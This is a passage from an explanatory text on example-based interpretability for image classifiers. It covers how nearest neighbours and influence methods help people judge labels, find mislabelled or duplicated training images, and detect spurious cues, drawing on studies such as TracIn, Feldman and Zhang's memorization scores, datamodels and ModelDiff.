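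Even a better-designed stand-in would not show whether examples lead people to trust wrong labels. The second network was trained only to tell right labels from wrong ones, using thousands of examples for which the answer was given. It has no tendency to accept a label because the pictures look convincing, as people do, and that tendency is what makes examples risky for them.

### Images that explain a single unit

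Researchers also use examples to explain one unit of a network, such as a single channel, instead of a whole prediction. They can show the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, or generate a synthetic image that activates it as strongly as possible. Synthetic images often look like strange textures, though they might seem more faithful because they contain little besides what the unit responds to.

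In 2021, Borowski and colleagues showed people either natural photographs or synthetic images for a unit in the network, then asked which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. People were right about 92% of the time with natural photographs and 82% with synthetic images, where chance was 50%. The task was fairly easy because the two new photographs differed greatly in how strongly they activated the unit. Later that year, Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task, asking people to predict which of two patches of a photograph would reduce the unit's response more if covered. Accuracy was about 67% with either kind of image and 60% with no images. Natural examples seem to be at least as good as synthetic ones, but they help much less when people must work out which part of a photograph the unit responds to.

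### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from what the comparison group saw. In the experiment with heatmaps, the comparison group saw the label and confidence, but before each question they also got a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images that the network had classified correctly and confidently. The experiment therefore measured what the nearest images add to other images of the same class. Compared with no images, neighbours might have helped more, or led to more misplaced trust. The study of matched patches also showed everyone three to six images of the class. Ford and Keane had no group without examples, so their results show that typical neighbours work better than ordinary ones, but not whether either works better than no examples.

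Expertise in what the photographs show should matter too, but there is little evidence on it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated their ImageNet experiment with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision, whose expertise was in neural networks rather than the things photographed. The six who saw neighbours judged 76.7% of labels correctly, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM. A dog breeder might notice that the three neighbours have the wrong coat, and so benefit from examples that mislead other people. Laypeople who saw neighbours did no better on breeds they said they knew (56.4%) than on the rest (57.8%), but recognising a breed's name takes far less knowledge than a breeder has.

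Debatable labels can also distort the results. In the ImageNet experiment, people shown neighbours were not the most accurate group on images of medium difficulty. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that about 63% of the medium-difficulty images this group misjudged had debatable labels. Some of these people may have judged the photograph sensibly and still been marked wrong.

A fairer test of similar examples would have three groups judge the same labels from the same network. One group would see only the label, another would also see random training images of the predicted class, and the third would instead see the images of that class nearest to the input. If the third group accepted more correct labels than the other two and no more incorrect ones, the similarity itself would have helped.

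## Using examples to find faults in a classifier and its dataset

The participants in those studies had to judge one label from a few pictures. An engineer who maintains the classifier that labelled our cat "dog" can search the whole dataset, investigate anything suspicious, and then correct the data or alter some images to find out whether she was right. She only needs the examples to narrow her search, so a method that produces poor explanations may still work well for her.

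### Mislabelled images

Checking 50,000 labels by hand takes a long time, so the engineer needs a ranking that puts the wrong ones near the top. A popular choice is to rank images by self-influence, the estimated influence of a training image on its own loss. If someone has mislabelled a cat as "dog", the network learns little from the other training images that would lead it to predict that label, and can fit it only by learning that image. The loss on the image would be much higher if it were left out of the training set, so its self-influence is high.

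To compute the score, we treat training image $z$ as its own query. If $g_z$ is the gradient of its loss, the influence function and TracIn give

$$\frac{1}{n}\,g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_c \eta_c\,\|g_{z,c}\|^2,$$

where $g_{z,c}$ is the gradient at checkpoint $c$. The engineer scores every training image, inspects the images from the top of the list down, corrects the wrong labels and trains a new network.

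Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, and she finds 2,000 of them by inspecting the top 5,000 images. Her recall (the share of the errors she found) is 80%, and her precision (the share of inspected images with wrong labels) is 40%. A random 5,000 images would contain about 250 errors.

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) got a similar result on CIFAR-10. They changed 5,000 of the training labels (10%), each to the incorrect class that a network trained on clean data scored highest. The first 10,000 images in TracIn's ranking, a fifth of the training set, included more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the same number of images ranked by the influence function or by representer points included less than half.

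TracIn's use of checkpoints probably explains much of its lead. By the end of training, the network gave 99.6% of the training images the label in the dataset, so it had learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong labels. The errors therefore show up less in the final weights, which are all the other two methods use, than in earlier ones. The checkpoints also ranked different errors near the top, with many mislabelled deer and frogs in an early one and more trucks in a later one.

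However, it is not clear that this task needs influence at all. Pruthi and colleagues used only the last layer on CIFAR-10, where the squared length of the gradient is

$$\|g_z\|^2 = \|r_z\|^2\,\|h_z\|^2$$

if we leave the biases aside. Here $r_z$ is the residual and $h_z$ the last embedding. The score is thus the size of the network's error on the image, multiplied by the size of its embedding and added up over training. A simple record of each image's loss during training should give a similar ranking, but they did not include one in the comparison.

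### Cheaper rankings

The evidence on using plain loss to find wrong labels is mixed, and it does not come from photographs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang found flipped labels faster with self-influence than with the highest training loss, but they used a logistic regression on about 4,000 e-mails. In *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (2020), however, plain loss found more wrong labels than influence functions or representer points, however many examples people inspected. The data in that study seem to come from a time-series archive.

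A loss measured only at the end of training misses the errors that the network has memorised. The area under the margin (AUM) catches more of them by averaging the margin over the whole training run. The margin is the network's score for the label in the dataset minus its highest score for any other label. Suppose a cat mislabelled "dog" has a margin of −0.7 early in training, −0.3 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. The final margin is typical of a correctly labelled image, but the average is −0.05. A correctly labelled dog with margins of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.96 averages 0.77. To set the cut-off below which an image is treated as mislabelled, the method gives some images a label that must be wrong and computes their AUM values. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), the cut-off is the 99th percentile of those values.

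Confident learning avoids memorisation in another way, by using probabilities from networks that were not trained on the image in question. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares it with an audit that needs only the finished network. The paper scores both by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. Across several sets of wrong labels for CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.967 to 0.998 for confident learning and 0.958 to 0.995 for the audit. Confident learning needed four further training runs, which is practical for CIFAR-10.

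Both methods were worse at estimating how many labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10H, a set of labels collected from people, the true error rate was 5.2%. Confident learning gave an estimate of 4.1%, and the audit gave 1.4%. An engineer who relied on the audit's estimate and stopped after correcting 1.4% of the labels would leave nearly three quarters of the errors in place.

No influence method is consistently best either. In *Integrated Influence* (2025), all the attribution methods had similar AUCs on 1,000-image samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels flipped. In *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023), TracIn did better than a training-free score on CIFAR-100 but worse on Fashion-MNIST, perhaps because the network had memorised some wrong labels before the first checkpoint. It makes sense to start with the average loss or margin, then plant some wrong labels and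 check whether self-influence finds more of them than the simpler measure does. With a small set of carefully checked images, one can also look for training images that raise the loss on that set, as *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) does.

Tests with planted errors make rankings look better than they would in practice, because the tests usually plant more errors than a real dataset would contain. For example, a method might flag 90% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. If 2,500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, it flags 2,250 wrong labels and 2,375 correct ones, so its precision is about 49%. If only 250 are wrong, it flags 225 wrong labels and nearly 2,500 correct ones, and its precision falls to 8%.

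### Rare images that look like errors

Many of these false alarms will be unusual photographs with the right label. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how far networks depend on having seen an image in order to label it correctly. Their memorization score for training image $i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

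which is self-influence measured in accuracy instead of loss. To estimate it, they trained networks on random subsets with 70% of the images, 4,000 of them for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Each network counts towards the first probability for the images it trained on and towards the second for all the others, so the same networks provide a score for every image.

An image can have a high memorization score because it is mislabelled or because it is atypical. Suppose that networks label a photo of a cat "dog", matching its incorrect dataset label, 95% of the time if they trained on it and 10% of the time if they did not. The difference, 0.85, is its memorization score. A correctly labelled tan cat on grass could have the same score if all the other cats in the dataset are white and sit on sofas. Feldman and Zhang found that images with scores near 1 were a mixture of atypical, highly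 ambiguous and mislabelled ones. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25, which is probably too many for all of them to be mislabelled.

Deleting everything at the top of the list is therefore a bad idea. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had scores of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered accuracy by around 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images. Deletion can also make a bias worse. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) aims to find the few training images that go against a misleading pattern, such as our tan cat outdoors. These images are correctly labeled and a network needs them to unlearn the pattern, so deleting them as errors will strengthen it.

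Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that would make the scores 720 times faster to compute. They trained one network on all the images, kept its embeddings and retrained only the last layer on each subset. The number of images scoring above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The embeddings already placed memorised images close to others with the same label, so the last layer could classify them without memorising them. This is another reason to distrust self-influence scores computed from the last layer of a finished network.

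The effect of a training image on how networks classify other images can help distinguish rare photographs from labelling errors. If training on a photograph of a tan cat makes networks more accurate on another tan cat in the test set, the photograph is worth keeping. A mislabelled cat should rarely help in this way, unless the test set contains a copy with the same wrong label.

### Test images with a copy in the training set

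Copies like that do exist, and they make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for them in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a nearest-neighbour search:

1. Train a small network on the training set and compute the embeddings of all training and test images, scaled to length 1.
2. Find the training image closest to each test image.
3. Have a person look at the pairs, starting with the closest, and label each as an exact duplicate, a near-duplicate (the same shot with different processing), very similar, or different.
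4. Stop after 20 "different" pairs in a row.

They repeated the search within the test set. The table gives the number of test images affected by any of the three kinds of duplicate, and the average change in six networks' error rates when new images replaced the duplicates.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
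| Share of the test set | 3.25% | 10% |
| Average rise in error rate | 0.4 points | 2.7 points |

Barz and Denzler describe the change as a 9% to 14% drop in accuracy, but these figures are increases relative to the original error rate. For example, ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.26% to 5.77%, a relative increase of 9.7%. The ranking of the six networks hardly changed. Only two swapped places on CIFAR-10, and they had been 0.01 percentage points apart.

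Even the smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the duplicates. ResNet-110 made about 526 errors on the original CIFAR-10 test set and 577 on the new one. Only the replacement images, at most 325 of them, differ between the two sets, so they account for all 51 extra errors. The error rate on them is therefore 16% or more, three times the average. They must have been harder than ordinary test images, perhaps because Barz and Denzler accepted only candidates that did not duplicate anything already in the dataset. ResNet-110 made no errors on the 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set. If we drop those images without replacing them, its error rate rises to 5.41%, compared with 5.77% on the new test set. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 28.3% instead of 29.2%, up from about 26% on the original test set.

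Duplicates may matter less when they come from pre-training data. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing test images with near-duplicates in the pre-training data barely changed the results. The labels in that data may differ from those in the test set, so memorising the duplicates may not help.

Influence is another way to find copies. Networks trained on a copy of a test image should be much better at classifying that image than networks that were not. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of a training image and a test image in CIFAR-100 where a memorised training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%.

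Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels for the same purpose. They showed online workers each CIFAR-10 test image alongside the ten training images with the highest weights and asked which came from the same scene. More than half of the workers picked the same training image for about 10% of the test images, three times the share that Barz and Denzler found. Part of the difference must come from the question, since photographs of the same scene need not be duplicates. Showing ten candidates per test image also gives a majority ten chances to be wrong.

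The nearest-neighbour search also returns many pairs that are not duplicates, so Barz and Denzler inspected the pairs by hand instead of relying on a distance cut-off. At 32 by 32 pixels, for example, two different red cars on white backgrounds can look almost identical.

### Predictions that depend on a few training images

A correct prediction may depend on very little data. To find such cases, Ilyas and colleagues remove the training images with the highest datamodel weights for a test image, first 10, then 20, 40 and so on. Each time, they train several networks on the rest and record the average margin for the correct class. They then estimate how many removals would bring the margin to zero and add 20% to be safe. If the margin is 0.8 after 20 removals and −0.4 after 40, the line between these points crosses zero at about 33, and the final estimate is 40.

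Ilyas and colleagues tested how many training images must be removed to change a classifier's prediction for a given CIFAR-10 test image. For about half of the 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer was enough, or at most half a percent of the training set. A fifth needed fewer than 40 removals. Training networks without the chosen images confirmed over 90% of these estimates. Mislabelling training images has a larger effect than removing them, since mislabelling 35 well-chosen images was enough to change the prediction for half of the test images.

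These numbers are upper limits, because the search may have missed a smaller set that would also change the prediction. A low number is therefore a reliable warning, but a prediction with a high number isn't necessarily safe.

A low number can also occur when nothing is wrong with the training images. Some test images are ambiguous, and their margin is so small that almost any loss of support will change the label. Others show something rare. If only 30 training photographs show hairless cats, predictions for hairless cats should depend on those 30, and the remedy is to collect more. The engineer has to look at the images the search removed, and has more reason to worry if they all come from one photographer or are copies of the test image.

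For an error like the one on our cat, she can reverse the search and remove the images with the most negative weights for "cat" until the networks label it correctly. Ilyas and colleagues included removals of this kind when they compared the datamodels' predictions with retrained networks. Over all the removals they tried on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96.

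### Cues that nobody suspects

The hardest fault to find is a misleading cue, such as a watermark that happens to appear on most photographs of one class. A network that relies on the watermark will do well on any test set with the same watermark and fail elsewhere.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks with known faults of this kind. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% moved and sound if fewer than 10% did.

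They then used the influence function to rank the training images. For query images that contained the cue, the faulty networks' top-ranked training images contained it more often. For query images without the cue, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks. But they made this comparison with the identical class test, which considers only the classes of the top-ranked images, so it would not detect a change that a person might notice, such as from dogs without a tag to dogs with one.

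The test can make a faulty network look better. If all the images with a tag belong to one class, a network that matches images by their tags will also match them by class, so it will pass the test more often.

Their study with people is more convincing. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some of the participants about possible cues. The table gives the median answers.

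| Shown besides the predictions | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw influential training images gave the same median answer whether the classifier was faulty or sound. Among those who did not know about the cues, the images lowered the ratings of both classifiers from 4 to 3. The images seem to have made people warier in general without helping them tell the two apart. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined, so users can test whether a classifier relies on tags only if they think of tags first.

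*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to measure how well explanations do this, but a person may not notice a difference that a computer can measure.

Examples are more useful once the engineer has a suspicion. If she thinks the network associates grass with dogs, she should choose query images that show grass and check whether grass is more common in the top-ranked training images than in training images of dogs in general. Then she should put grass behind cats photographed indoors. Suppose the network labels 200 such cats correctly, and 60 of them become "dog" on grass but only 10 on sand. The difference shows that grass itself makes the network more likely to label a cat "dog". Without the sand, she could not rule out that any change of background would have the same effect.

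### Comparing two ways of training

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, found several cues without suspecting them beforehand, by comparing two ways of training a network on the same data. They fit a datamodel for every test image under each procedure and scale each list of weights to length 1. From the first list, they subtract the part that points in the same direction as the second:

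$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \langle \theta^{(1)}, \theta^{(2)}\rangle\,\theta^{(2)}.$$

With only two training images, the lists might be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. The remainder is $(0.6, 0)$, so the first training image matters only under the first procedure. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these remainders vary most across the test set. For each direction, a person looks at the test images that lie furthest along it, guesses which feature they share, and adds it to other images to test the guess.

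In one comparison, Shah and colleagues studied networks trained with and without data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. A group of test images turned out to show spiders on webs. When the researchers laid a faint web over other images, average confidence in "spider" rose by 11% for networks trained with augmentation and 1% for those without. Augmentation had made the networks more accurate overall, so accuracy alone would not have exposed this fault.

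One CIFAR-10 experiment compared two training procedures, the first with a high learning rate and small batches and the second with a low learning rate and large batches. One group of images showed two-coloured dogs, but the pictures were too small to reveal which feature mattered. The datamodels helped identify it, because black-and-white training images from other classes affected predictions for these dogs only under the second procedure. Adding a small black-and-white patch to images raised confidence in "dog" by 14% under the second procedure and 9% under the first. A patch with two rectangles, roughly like the front of a truck, raised confidence in "truck" by 7% under the second and 2% under the first.

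An engineer may mistake a feature that the retrieved images share, such as the triangular ears on ten cats, for one that the networks use. Adding the feature to other images guards against this mistake, and using the same patch on both sets of networks guards against effects that any patch would have. The method finds only differences between the two procedures, however. If both produce networks that associate grass with dogs, the subtraction removes the grass along with everything else they share, and the engineer would need a third procedure that avoids the fault to see it.
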